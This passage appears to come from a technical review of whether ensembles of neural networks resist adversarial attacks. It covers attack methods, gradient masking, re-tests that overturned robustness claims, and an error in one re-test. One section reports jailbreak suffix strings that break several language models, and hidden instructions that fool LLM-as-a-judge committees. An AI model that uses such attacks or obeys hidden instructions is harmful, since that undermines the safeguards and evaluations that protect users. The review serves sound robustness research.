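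This is consistent with the linear example, where the gain came from gradients that partly cancel at the same image. Petrov and colleagues consider each member's gradients across all inputs, so they have to assume the worst alignment and cannot account for this cancellation. They acknowledge that their framework may be conservative. They also smoothed each member before averaging, although two other groups had found that smoothing the finished ensemble certifies more robustness.

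Low robustness may be the right behaviour on some of these images. In one CIFAR-10 example, six members split between "horse" and "deer". The smallest gap among the members was 0.09, but the ensemble's was 0.0069. Petrov and colleagues think a person would probably hesitate over the picture, and suggest that the near-tie is a sign of better calibration. The same disagreement that removes the certificate would lead an ensemble that rejects uncertain images to reject this one.

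## Accuracy tests of plain ensembles

Robustness certificates guarantee little for plain deep ensembles at the usual perturbation budgets, so the evidence on their robustness comes from attacks. The experiments below test plain ensembles, whose members are trained separately with no penalty for being alike. The attackers range from those with full access to the ensemble to those who see only its outputs.

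### Ten networks against eight steps

In *Ensemble Methods as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations Against Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Strauss, Hanselmann and colleagues proposed ensembling as a complete defence and said they were the first to do so. They trained ensembles of ten small convolutional networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and assumed that the attacker knows every parameter. They attacked the ensembles with FGSM and with eight steps of the basic iterative method, which is PGD without a random starting point.

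They computed each attack in two ways. The first used the gradient of a single member, which makes it a transfer attack on the ensemble. The second averaged the gradients of all ten members' losses. The table gives the percentage of test images classified correctly when the members differed only in their random starting weights. Attack budgets are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Data and attack | One network, attacked directly | Ensemble, attack on one member | Ensemble, averaged gradient |
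|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, FGSM, ε = 0.3 | 37.9 | 61.0 | 45.2 |
| MNIST, eight steps, ε = 0.2 | 9.1 | 65.2 | 88.8 |
| CIFAR-10, FGSM, ε = 0.03 | 17.8 | 45.4 | 33.0 |
| CIFAR-10, eight steps, ε = 0.02 | 11.9 | 52.3 | 68.3 |

Without an attack, ensembling also raised accuracy, from 99.1% to 99.4% on MNIST and from 79.8% to 84.5% on CIFAR-10. This made ensembling attractive, because most defences of the time lowered accuracy without an attack.

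In the FGSM rows, the attacker does better with ten gradients than with one, as expected. The eight-step rows show the reverse. The ten-gradient attack there must be a poor one, because an attacker who has all ten gradients can ignore nine of them and do at least as well as with one. The 88.8% and 68.3% are therefore too high, and on these figures the ensemble's robust accuracy at the eight-step budgets is at most 65.2% and 52.3%.

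Strauss and colleagues called the reversal surprising, and suggested that the members' gradients point towards different peaks of the loss and interfere with each other. The number and size of the attack steps could have made this worse. Eight steps of 0.025 add up to exactly 0.2, so a pixel reaches the edge of the budget only if all eight steps move it in the same direction. If two of the eight go the other way, the pixel moves only half that distance.

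The choice of gradient may matter too. The cross-entropy loss has almost no gradient for a member that is confidently right and a large one for a member that is confidently wrong, so an average of ten such gradients comes mostly from members that the attack has already fooled. If the loss is instead computed on the averaged probability, its gradient gives most weight to members that are still undecided, which are the ones an attacker would want to target. The paper tests neither explanation.

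The paper also tested other ways of making ensemble members differ. Adding Gaussian noise to the training images gave the highest accuracy under attack, but much of the gain came from the noise itself rather than from ensembling. On MNIST, noise raised a single network's accuracy under the eight-step attack from 9.1% to 54.3%. Bagging (resampling the training data) beat random starting weights alone in all eight comparisons, by 2.5 to 12 percentage points.

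That last result seems to conflict with *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks*, in which Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues (2022) expect resampling to be ineffective. They reason that resampling varies the networks along the directions in which natural images vary, while attacks exploit directions perpendicular to those. The bagged networks also had different starting weights, so the experiment measured only what resampling adds to the effect of those weights. The attack was too weak for the experiment to settle the disagreement.

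The paper's comparison with adversarial training is also of little use. The adversarially trained network scored 17.78% on CIFAR-10 under FGSM, exactly the same as the undefended network, so either the training had no effect or something went wrong with it. Strauss and colleagues acknowledged in their conclusion that they had tested only simple attacks.

### What happens after 500 steps

In *Strength in Numbers*, Grefenstette, Stanforth and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) ran the attack for much longer. They used CIFAR-10, a budget of 8/255 and Wide ResNets, which are much larger and more accurate than the networks in the earlier experiment. Their ensembles average the members' probabilities, and their attacks differentiate through the whole ensemble. One attack takes the sign-based steps of standard PGD. The other uses Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each pixel, and usually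 lowered accuracy more. The table shows accuracy in percent under the Adam attack, with no adversarial training.

| Model | 5 steps | 20 steps | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 29 | 9 | 4 |
| Two networks, averaged | 52 | 38 | 2 |
| Four networks, averaged | 48 | 43 | not reported |

After twenty steps, the pair seemed to be 29 points more robust than a single network. After 500 steps, it was 2 points less robust, which is probably noise. The pair also did no better under the sign-based attack, scoring 13% against the single network's 16%. Averaging two networks slowed the attack but did not stop it. A twenty-step test would therefore have made the defence look successful, and Strauss and colleagues used only eight steps.

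The accuracies in the table are also favorable because Grefenstette and colleagues picked, for each model, the point in training at which it scored best against a five-step attack. By the end of training, accuracy under a twenty-step attack had fallen to 1% for the single network and 30% for the pair.

They concluded that ensembles on their own are "not very robust". This roughly matches the linear example, where two members can at best multiply the perturbation an attacker needs by 1.41, which is little help at 8/255. But two is a small ensemble, and there is no 500-step result for the plain ensemble of four. It is also unclear from the written description whether the two plain copies were trained on separate losses or a shared one, and they would be a deep ensemble in the strict sense only if the losses were separate.

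### Adversarial training and the comparison at equal cost

The more positive half of *Strength in Numbers* covers ensembles trained adversarially as a single model. For each batch of images, training attacks the averaged prediction with seven sign-based steps, then updates every member to reduce the averaged prediction's combined loss on the clean and attacked images. Training therefore never includes an attack aimed at a single member.

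A fair comparison needs a single network that costs as much to run as the pair. Grefenstette and colleagues made one by widening the network by half, which roughly doubles its number of parameters. They also trained two networks adversarially on their own and averaged them afterwards. These are the accuracies after 500 steps:

| Adversarially trained model | Sign-based steps | Adam steps |
|---|---|---|
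| One network | 46 | 44 |
| One wider network, about twice the parameters | 47 | 47 |
| Two networks trained separately, then averaged | 49 | 47 |
| Two networks trained as one model | 55 | 52 |

Averaging two separately trained robust networks raised accuracy under attack by three points over a single one, about as much as using the same resources to widen one network. Training the pair as one model added another five or six points. Like every adversarially trained model in the paper, the jointly trained pair was less accurate on unaltered images, classifying 87% correctly, compared with 95% for the plain pair.

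Joint training also produces members very different from those of a deep ensemble. In a jointly trained ensemble of four, individual members classified between 49% and 79% of clean images correctly, and the ensemble classified 87.6% correctly. Under attack, individual members scored between 24% and 44%, and the ensemble scored 49.7%. Grefenstette and colleagues guess that each member is more confident on the images where it is robust, and so has more weight in the average on those images, but they did not test this. Increasing the number of members from two to four did not clearly help, since both ensembles scored 52% after twenty steps.

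These figures are more trustworthy than the ones for plain ensembles under short attacks. For the ensemble of four, the group kept doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy stopped falling, at about 100 steps. Because the softmax layer inside each member might mask gradients, they also attacked a version that averaged the members' raw scores. Its accuracy was 48.7%, only a point lower.

Plain ensembles have no matching comparison, because the wider network always had adversarial training. Such a comparison would show little anyway, since the plain pair's accuracy under attack was only 2%. The case for using several networks has also weakened in settings without attacks. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) found that one larger network can match an ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates on photographs that differ from the training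 data. That study covers natural changes in the data, so its results don't directly apply to attacks.

### Combining weak defences

Ensemble members may need to differ from one another more than random starting weights can make them. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) tested that idea on three combined defences, none of which is a deep ensemble, though one is close. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the defence and searched for the smallest change that fooled it, instead of setting a fixed budget. They reported the average Euclidean distance between the original and altered images, with pixels from 0 to 1, so larger numbers mean a stronger defence.

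Abbasi and Gagné's "specialists+1" is the method most similar to a deep ensemble. It combines one network trained on all the classes with many specialists, each trained on a subset of classes that attacks tend to confuse, or on the remaining classes. For ten digits, the ensemble has 21 networks. Abbasi and Gagné hoped that no single image could fool all of them, so attacked images would produce split votes and low confidence.

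He et al. added up the losses of all the networks that could predict the target class and minimised the sum. The attack succeeded on all 100 MNIST images in their sample. Each time, every one of those networks voted for the attacker's class, so the ensemble was wrong with the highest confidence it can express. The average distance was 2.50, which they report as 81.2% more than for a single network.

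Even this 81.2% may overstate the ensemble's robustness. It matches the increase from 1.38, their figure for an undefended MNIST classifier, to 2.50. The 1.38 appears to come from an attack that succeeded if it produced any wrong class, whereas the attack on the specialists had to produce a randomly chosen class, which is harder.

The other two combinations did no better. Feature squeezing compares a network's predictions on the original image, a version with fewer colours and a smoothed version, and flags the image if they differ. On MNIST, evading the combination took 23.3% more distortion than evading colour reduction alone. On CIFAR-10 it took less (0.60 against 0.95), presumably because the two attacks had different goals.

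The last test combined three separately published detectors and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. The distance needed for a successful attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.11 with no detector to 0.18 with all three. He and colleagues then checked how often an image built to evade one detector also evaded another. Images that evaded Gong and colleagues' detector also evaded Feinman and colleagues' detector 96% of the time, so adding the second detector to the first does little for security. In the other direction, the rate was only 21%.

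*ATHENA* (2020) still argues for combining weak defences. It concedes that two or three are unlikely to cover every kind of attack, and proposes many more, each a classifier trained on images transformed in a different way. He and colleagues tested small or fixed collections, so their results don't rule out this approach. But they do show that such a defence must withstand an attacker who optimises against every component at once.

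### Attacks computed on another model

An attacker who can't see the target's parameters needs a surrogate, a separate model on which to compute a transfer attack. *TRS* (2021) counts a transfer as successful only if both models classify the original correctly and misclassify the altered version. For a targeted attack, both must also predict the class the attacker wanted.

If an adversarial image made on a surrogate model transfers, the target is vulnerable to it, whether or not the target masks its gradients. A failed transfer doesn't show that the target is robust, because the target may have other adversarial examples just as close to the original, in directions that the surrogate's gradient does not reveal.

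Images made to fool other networks are also a useful check on direct attacks. Grefenstette and colleagues tested the ensembles on images that had fooled two other standard networks every time. The plain ensemble of two classified only 22% of them correctly and the plain ensemble of four 24%, compared with 26% for the single network. The same ensembles had scored 38% and 43% under twenty steps of direct attack. Images made without access to the ensembles therefore lowered accuracy more than an attack with full access, which is a clear sign that twenty steps were too few. After 500 steps, the direct attack was the stronger of the two.

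An attack computed on one network can also fool others that were trained separately. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *DVERGE*, explain this with earlier evidence that networks trained on the same data learn the same fine patterns, which help classification but mean nothing to a person. They plotted the predictions of three plain ResNet-20 networks around a CIFAR-10 image, and all three misclassified the image when it was shifted in the direction of an attack computed on a different ensemble.

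Gradients at right angles would not necessarily stop attacks from transferring between networks. As *TRS* points out, two networks can have almost the same boundary between two classes even if their gradients are at right angles nearly everywhere. To prevent transfer, the gradients also have to change slowly. The linear example misses this problem because its gradients don't change at all.

Penrod, Termotto and colleagues (2022), in *Success of Uncertainty-Aware Deep Models Depends on Data Manifold Geometry*, ran a transfer attack on both deep ensembles and DUQ. They tested six methods. The other four were SNGP, Monte Carlo dropout, a Bayesian neural network and SWAG, which averages networks sampled around the end of a single training run. For each one they trained a proxy, an ordinary network that learns to copy the target's answers, and attacked the proxy with PGD under a Euclidean budget.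 On MNIST the proxies got at most 8.5% of the altered images right. The targets did much better:

| Target model on MNIST | Accuracy (%) | Average size of change |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian neural network | 90.2 | 2.7 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 90.4 | 3.3 |
| SNGP | 85.5 | 4.2 |
| DUQ | 43.5 | 8.7 |
| Deep ensemble, 30 members | 85.9 | 10.9 |
| SWAG | 37.8 | 12.4 |

The ensemble kept twice as many correct answers as DUQ despite facing larger changes. Penrod and colleagues' explanation is that images of digits occupy only a few of the directions available in pixel space. The members' boundaries vary freely in the unused directions, so a change that crosses one boundary may leave the other members correct, whereas DUQ has only one boundary. On the two-dimensional crescents problem, where the data use every direction, the ensemble scored 39.6% and DUQ 30.6%, and all six methods fell between 30%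 and 40%.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment is a weak test of it. Penrod and colleagues tuned each attack until it fooled the *proxy* to a similar degree, which let the size of the change vary more than fourfold between methods. Apart from the ensemble, the methods that did well were exactly those given small changes. SNGP also has a single boundary, yet it matched the ensemble when given changes less than half as large as DUQ's. One ordinary network may also approximate another single network better than it approximates an average of thirty, which would weaken the attack on the ensemble.

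The distances suggest that all these attacks were inefficient. The nominal budget was 25, while changing an MNIST image from entirely black to entirely white moves it by 28. If the pixel scales are the same, He and colleagues fooled 21 networks at once with changes averaging 2.50, less than a quarter of the average change that left Penrod's ensemble 86% correct. The 86% describes the ensemble's accuracy only against this proxy.

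The success of a transfer attack depends heavily on the surrogate, the network used to compute the adversarial images. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that images computed on adversarially trained networks transferred to other networks significantly better than images computed on ordinary ones. The experiment used 36 image-classifier architectures, all adversarially trained in the same way. The older transfer tests of ensembles used ordinary surrogates, so they probably understate the risk.

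### Shared weaknesses in current models

The 2017 and 2018 figures come from small or dated image classifiers, and newer research mostly does not test plain ensembles. Recent ensemble defences such as *Learning from Peers* (2025) and *CEAR* (2026) train the members to complement one another instead of training them separately. Other recent work examines the assumption behind plain ensembles that separate models fail on different inputs.

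*Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) counts how many different altered inputs an attacker needs to break a given share of a pool of models. The fewer inputs the attacker needs, the more weaknesses the models share. The networks in one MNIST pool differed only in their starting weights, as in a deep ensemble. They shared more weaknesses than a pool that also mixed architectures and training methods, which took substantially more distinct inputs to break at an attack budget of 0.05 and kept its advantage at larger budgets.

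Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues then studied language models, where the attack is a string of text added to a harmful request. For eight models from five developers, their search needed 5.4 strings on average to break all eight. After they trained the models further on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a practice called distillation, the number fell to 4.1. In a pool of six models, mostly from the Qwen family, it fell from 3.3 to 3.1, and then to 1.7 after more training on answers from Claude Opus 4.6. A better search might need fewer strings. These experiments did not test a combined prediction, but a vote among models that share a teacher is unlikely to be a good defense if one string can break several of them.

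Averaging probabilities is harder for language models, which produce whole answers, than for image classifiers, so the usual counterpart of an ensemble is a committee that votes. *Adversarial Attacks on LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2025) studied attacks that hide instructions in the text a model is grading. It found that committees resisted these attacks better than single judges, and it recommends mixing architectures. However, attacks written for one judge worked on others between 50.5% and 62.6% of the time. The committees had up to seven members, but the paper names only five judge models, so it is unclear how varied the largest committees were.

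*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) derives the benefit of a larger voting committee by assuming that the models err independently, a condition attackers are well placed to break. Suppose an attack fools each model 40% of the time. With independent errors, it fools a majority of three models 35% of the time and a majority of five 32% of the time. If the models always fail together, the rate stays at 40% regardless of the committee's size. If the attack fools each model 60% of the time and errors are independent, the committee does worse than a single model, with a majority of five fooled 68% of the time.

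CLIP is a family of networks trained on pairs of images and captions, and many current image systems build on it. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) presents perturbations that can each be added to any image and that transfer across CLIP models, datasets and tasks. If all the members of an ensemble start from CLIP, they could inherit the same flaw.

*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) uses CLIP as the surrogate for attacks on defended CIFAR-10 classifiers, including three ensembles. The defences cut the attack's success rate to about 15–30% for both the ensembles and the single networks, all of which were adversarially trained.

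## Repeat tests that overturned claims of ensemble robustness

Plain ensembles lose nearly all their accuracy under long attacks, so several groups changed how the members train or how the ensemble combines them, and reported large gains. Most of these gains disappeared when other researchers attacked the defences harder. Usually the original attack had stopped too early or followed a misleading gradient, but in one case the repeat test had a serious error.

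### Members that disagree about the wrong classes

Pang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity*, trained three ResNet-20 networks together to agree on the right class and disagree about the others. For a picture of a dog, every network might give "dog" a probability of 0.7, but one might split the remaining 0.3 between car, frog and ship, and another between plane, truck and cat. An image altered to make the second network answer "cat" should have less effect on the first, which gives "cat" almost no probability.

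The method, adaptive diversity promoting (ADP), takes each member's probabilities for the wrong classes and rescales them into a vector of length 1. With these vectors as the columns of a matrix $\tilde M$, the diversity of the ensemble is

$$\mathrm{ED} = \det\big(\tilde M^{\top} \tilde M\big).$$

This is the squared volume that the vectors span. It equals 1 when they are all at right angles and 0 when two of them coincide. Training adds up the members' cross-entropy losses and subtracts a reward,

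$$\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{F}) + \beta \log \mathrm{ED},$$

where $\mathcal{H}(\mathcal{F})$ is the entropy of the averaged prediction. Pang and colleagues proved that the diversity term has no effect on the best solution without the entropy term. With $\alpha = 0$, every member should still put all its probability on the right class, which leaves nothing to distribute among the wrong ones.

On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.01, the ADP ensemble kept 48.4% accuracy under PGD, against 23.4% for three networks trained without the reward. It also had a slightly lower error rate on unaltered images, 6.56% against 6.78%. The comparison ensemble is practically a deep ensemble, because its members had different starting weights and separate losses. At a budget of 0.02, under two-thirds of the usual 8/255, the comparison ensemble's accuracy was only 6.6%.

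Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested thirteen published defences, including ADP, and substantially lowered the accuracy of every one. They suspected that the earlier PGD attack on ADP had stopped too soon. It started each pixel at a random point within the budget and took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so a pixel that started on one side of its original value could not reach the limit on the other. This may be why, at a budget of 0.01, PGD was slightly less effective than the same attack started from the original image, which reduced accuracy to 46.6%.

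Another suspicious result, which Tramèr and colleagues point out, is that ADP seemed to beat adversarial training by 30.4% to 27.8% at a budget of 0.02. However, those two figures come from different attacks. In Pang's tables, ADP led by 31.0% to 27.8% when the attack started from the original image and trailed by 30.4% to 32.8% when it started from a random point. Even rough equality with adversarial training was suspicious for a method that never trains on attacked images.

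They then attacked the released model, changing one thing at a time:

| Attack on the ADP ensemble, ε = 0.01 | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Original PGD, 10 steps | 48 |
| Steps three times as large | 26 |
| 50 steps | 20 |
| 250 steps | 10 |
| 250 steps, three runs per image | 7 |
| Brendel and Bethge's attack added | 5 |
| That attack repeated on the remaining images | 0 |

Running PGD for more than 250 steps changed nothing, which suggests that it had converged. Brendel and Bethge's attack instead starts with a heavily altered image that the model already misclassifies, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original until the change fits the budget. Pang and colleagues had also used several attacks, but three were close variants of PGD and likely to fail together.

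The larger step size alone removed 22 of the 48 points. ADP had no robustness left at a budget of 0.01, less than a third of the usual one. Tramèr and colleagues did not run the stronger attack on the plain ensemble, so their test doesn't show whether ADP is more robust than that ensemble at smaller budgets.

### Codes and low-precision networks

Two more of the thirteen defences were ensembles. In the first, by Verma and Swami, each class has a code of zeros and ones, each network predicts one digit, and the ensemble picks the class whose code is nearest to the predicted digits. Its reported accuracy was 57% on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031.

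The attack left accuracy at nearly 40% with a budget of 0.5, so it must have been failing. With pixel values from 0 to 1, that budget lets an attacker turn every image into the same plain grey square, on which no classifier can beat guessing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to the code, which passed each network's output through a numerically unstable chain of a sigmoid, a logarithm, a softmax and a second logarithm. They removed the first two operations and used a loss based on the gap between raw scores, which brought accuracy below 20% at a budget of 0.031. Targeting each of the nine wrong classes in turn, with five random starts for each, brought it below 5%.

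The other ensemble, EMPIR, takes a majority vote of three networks, two of which use low-precision weights and activations. Its inventors reported 13.5% accuracy at a budget of 0.1 after 40 steps of PGD. Tramèr and colleagues ran 100 steps against the average of the three networks' probabilities, and accuracy fell to 1.5% at a budget of 0.031, less than a third of the original budget. Accuracy fell this far although averaging doesn't match the defence's majority vote, in which two wrong votes are enough whatever the third network predicts.

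### Members whose gradients cancel

An attack can run for thousands of steps and still overestimate an ensemble's robustness. In *MORA*, Yu, Gao and Xu (2022) tested defences that train members to resist each other's adversarial examples, including ADP, GAL, TRS and DVERGE. GAL penalises members whose gradients point the same way, TRS also penalises gradients that change quickly, and DVERGE trains each member on images altered to fool the others.

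Yu and colleagues give two reasons why attacks on such ensembles fail. Each member's softmax layer can leave almost no gradient when its prediction is very confident. The members' gradients also point in different directions, so they partly cancel when an attack adds them up. The attack then uses its allowed perturbation on a compromise between those directions, which may make most members misclassify the input without changing the ensemble's prediction.

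An ensemble that averages raw scores can also be wrong when most of its members are right. Suppose four members favour the right class by a margin of 1 and a fifth favours a wrong class by 5. The average then favours the wrong class by 0.2. An attacker may therefore do better by shifting one weak member's scores a lot than by shifting every member's scores a little.

The model-reweighing attack (MORA) takes advantage of this. At each step, it estimates how strongly the ensemble's output responds to each member's output and gives more weight to the gradients of members that are easier to exploit. Yu and colleagues applied it to ensembles that average probabilities, average raw scores or vote. Changes of up to 0.02 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100, both well below 8/255 (about 0.031), reduced the accuracy of most of the defences to 0% or close to it.

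Measured robustness depends a good deal on the attack budget. With perturbations of 0.01 on CIFAR-10, an eight-member GAL ensemble's accuracy ranged from roughly 15% to 40%, depending on the attack. The MORA attack converged far faster than the other attacks and found more adversarial examples.

### Ensembles that pick a member at random

Some ensembles don't average at all. A randomised ensemble picks one member for each input, with fixed probabilities $\alpha_i$, and returns that member's answer. This costs no more to run than a single network. Its expected accuracy on an altered image $x'$ is the total probability of the members that still get it right:

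$$\sum_{i=1}^{M} \alpha_i\,\mathbf{1}\big(f_i(x') = y\big).$$

Pinot and colleagues proposed a pair of this kind in 2020. The first network has ordinary adversarial training, and the second trains on images altered to fool the first. The researchers attacked the pair with a version of PGD that raises the members' average loss, weighted by each member's probability. The pair appeared about 15 percentage points more robust than the first network alone.

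Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, showed why this attack can miss adversarial examples. Take two linear members whose boundaries each lie at a distance of 0.8 from the image, in directions at right angles, and let the attacker move the image by 1. A step straight towards one boundary crosses it, which fools the ensemble whenever it picks that member. The averaged gradient points diagonally between the two. A full step that way gets only 0.71 closer to each boundary and fools neither member. (The numbers are illustrative, but the geometry is theirs.)

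Dbouk and Shanbhag's attack, ARC, takes the members one at a time, starting with the one the ensemble uses most often. For each member, it approximates the boundaries between classes by flat surfaces and finds the nearest one. It adds a push towards that surface to the perturbation built so far and rescales the result to fit the step size. It keeps the new perturbation only if the expected accuracy does not rise. After the last member, it repeats the cycle from the new image. For linear classifiers with two classes, Dbouk and Shanbhag proved that ARC always finds an adversarial example if one exists and all members classify the original correctly. This guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but the attack worked well on them.

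The table gives accuracy in percent at a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet. The single network is the first member of each pair.

| Data | Single network, PGD | Single network, ARC | Random pair, average-loss PGD | Random pair, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 53.6 | 49.0 | 66.0 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.7 | 42.4 | 61.1 | 40.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.3 | 18.4 | 33.4 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet | 24.3 | 21.0 | 35.9 | 19.5 |

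The apparent gain on CIFAR-10 disappears. Dbouk and Shanbhag also conclude that randomised ensembles are more vulnerable than a single adversarially trained network, but their comparison overstates the gap because it uses ARC to attack the pair and PGD to attack the single network. With ARC on both, the pair is 1.7 points worse than the single network on CIFAR-10, instead of 5, and 3 points better on SVHN. The second network contributes very little, since it scored 0% when attacked directly and the sampling probabilities that looked best under PGD picked the first network about 90% of the time.

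Restarts did not expose the problem. On CIFAR-10, average-loss PGD left 61.1% accuracy with no random start, 62.8% with one and 62.95% with ten restarts. Restarts normally can't raise measured accuracy, but this attack kept only the run with the highest average loss, even if another run had fooled a member, so searching more could make it weaker. For example, if one perturbation in a two-class problem lowers both members' probability for the right class to 0.51, the average loss is 0.67. If another lowers the probabilities to 0.45 and 0.95, the average loss is 0.42. The attack keeps the first perturbation, which fools neither member, and discards the second, which fools one.

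These results apply only partly to deep ensembles. A deep ensemble averages its members' probabilities, so attacking the loss of that average makes sense, though that loss can still have poor gradients.

### A front end that hid the gradient

The most extreme case of gradient masking among these re-tests came from a small addition to ordinary classifiers. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (*A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, 2024) put a denoising network in front of a trained classifier and froze the classifier's weights. They then trained the denoiser on adversarial examples for at most one pass through the data, at a learning rate of around one millionth. The denoiser barely changed the image, and accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same.

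PGD with 50 steps and five restarts reduced a plain ResNet-18's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91% to 0% at a perturbation budget of 8/255. With the front end in place, the same attack left accuracy at 88%. Because the front end returns nearly the same image it receives, Boytsov and colleagues then calculated each gradient as if the front end were absent and applied the resulting steps to the full model, which reduced its accuracy to 0%.

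The front end should not have hidden the gradient, because all its operations are differentiable and it has a skip connection, a shortcut that normally helps gradients flow. Boytsov and colleagues also checked for numerical faults. They demonstrated this gradient masking on three datasets and several kinds of network, but did not establish exactly how the training produces it.

Black-box attacks use only a model's outputs, not its gradients, so they should get round gradient masking. One such attack, Square, makes random changes to an image and keeps those that help the attack. Another, zero-order PGD, estimates the gradient by comparing outputs for slightly different images. Both worked on single models but failed on a randomised ensemble that picked one of three models for each query. The table gives accuracy in percent for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

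| Model | PGD, 50 steps, 5 restarts | Square | Zero-order PGD | PGD that bypasses the front end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0 | 1 | 3 | not applicable |
| One network with front end | 88 | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Random choice of three networks | 2 | 76 | 66 | not applicable |
| Random choice of three, with front ends | 89 | 74 | 64 | 3 |

The third row shows that the random choice of model defeats black-box attacks even without front ends. A black-box attack depends on detecting whether a tiny change to the image made the answer slightly worse. If one model scores the image before the change and another scores it after, the difference between the models can easily be larger than the effect of the change. The attack then keeps useless changes and discards useful ones. Averaging many queries for each image would reduce this noise but make the attack much longer.

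The random choice alone hardly slowed PGD. The three networks had the same architecture, and an image altered to fool one tended to fool the others, so each gradient was still useful to the attack. The front ends blocked the gradient attacks and the random choice blocked the black-box ones, but the ensemble as a whole had almost no robustness. A deep ensemble with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same image, so a black-box attack on it does not face the noise that the random choice adds.

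AutoAttack, a widely used package that combines several gradient attacks with Square, also overestimated robustness. Boytsov and colleagues built another randomised ensemble from models with light adversarial training, and it kept 90.8% accuracy under an expanded version of the package. At the time, the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that uses AutoAttack, scored 71.1%. Adversarial images computed without the front ends reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 18.2%. RobustBench does not accept randomised models, but anyone can run AutoAttack on one, and the package gives only an easily missed warning.

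### What restarts can and cannot show

Five restarts barely touched the front-end models, and ten made the attack on randomised pairs look slightly weaker. Restarts help with a different problem, in which a good attack sometimes gets stuck. If a single run breaks an image with probability $p$, and the runs are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ runs succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If each run of the attack has a $p = 0.1$ chance of succeeding on an input, at least one of ten runs succeeds 65% of the time, and 44 runs raise that to 99%. An evaluator who ran the attack once would report 90% accuracy for a model that repeated runs can break on almost every input.

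But $p$ differs between images. Suppose it is 0.5 for a fifth of them and zero for the rest. One run still breaks 10% of the images on average, but ten runs break only 20%, and more runs add almost nothing. The remaining images may still be vulnerable, because masked gradients can also make $p$ zero. In that case, the evaluator has to change the loss, the gradient or the whole attack. On the ADP ensemble, three runs of PGD lowered accuracy from 10% to 7%, and lowering it further required a different attack.

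Restarts can also make an attack on a randomized model look stronger than it is. A model that errs at random on 2% of its evaluations of any image, attacked or not, will err at least once in 50 tries on $1 - 0.98^{50}$, or 64%, of the images. An evaluator who counted those errors as successful attacks would report 36% robust accuracy, even though the model is right 98% of the time.

To separate luck from a real attack, the evaluator can save each altered image that fooled the model and test it again with fresh random choices. In the example, an image that fooled the model by luck will do so again in about 2 of 100 new trials, while an adversarial one will do so far more often. The accuracy over these new trials is the figure to report. As a control, the evaluator can also give the model each *unaltered* image 50 times. If that also produces errors on 64% of the images, the attack has contributed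 nothing. For a randomised ensemble of a few networks, Dbouk and Shanbhag avoided the problem by evaluating every member and adding up the probabilities.

An ordinary deep ensemble or DUQ model does not need these precautions, since an image that fools it once will fool it again. However, many networks use dropout during training, and Boytsov and colleagues point out that a model accidentally left in training mode keeps switching off units at random. It then behaves like a randomised ensemble.

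### *Ensemble everything everywhere* and the error in its re-test

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, who co-invented deep ensembles, returned to adversarial robustness with Stanislav Fort in *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). Their defence is a single network that acts as an ensemble of its own layers. Its input is a stack of copies of the image at several resolutions, each with random noise added, and many of its layers have a small classifier attached. An operation called CrossMax combines the layers' scores. It first shifts each layer's scores so that the highest is 0, then shifts each class's scores so that the highest across the layers is 0. For each class, it then returns one of the highest scores (the third highest in the released code), so that no single layer can dominate.

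The defence seemed robust because it did well under AutoAttack without adversarial training, and because attacks on it produced recognisable pictures. For example, an attack that started from a blank image and targeted the class "cat" resulted in an image with cat features. Attacks on robust models often have this effect, and it also suggested that the gradients were usable.

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*, still found severe gradient masking. They plotted the loss around an image and found a spiky surface that became much smoother when they held the random noise constant. They also tested the original attack by retraining the model's last layer so that every image was guaranteed to have an adversarial example nearby. The attack found it only 60% of the time.

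Their own attack replaced CrossMax with a plain average, found adversarial examples for that simpler model, and tried them on the full defence. It then averaged gradients over many random draws, ran a few more steps on the full defence, and repeated this last stage. The table gives percent accuracy on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255. The rows run from PGD to the repeated rounds, and each adds to the attack in the row before.

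| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Images made with a plain average | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Extra steps on the full defence | 19.8 | 12.5 |
| Repeated rounds (with the error) | 3.5 | 0.3 |
| Corrected attack | 11 | 14 |

Repeating the attack in rounds let it exceed its own perturbation limit of 8/255. In *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, Fort (2025) reports that he could not reproduce the result and found the cause in the code. Each round kept its changes within 8/255 of its starting image, but from the second round on, that image was the previous round's output. The largest change from the original image reached about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it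 could reach 160/255 with the default of 20 rounds.

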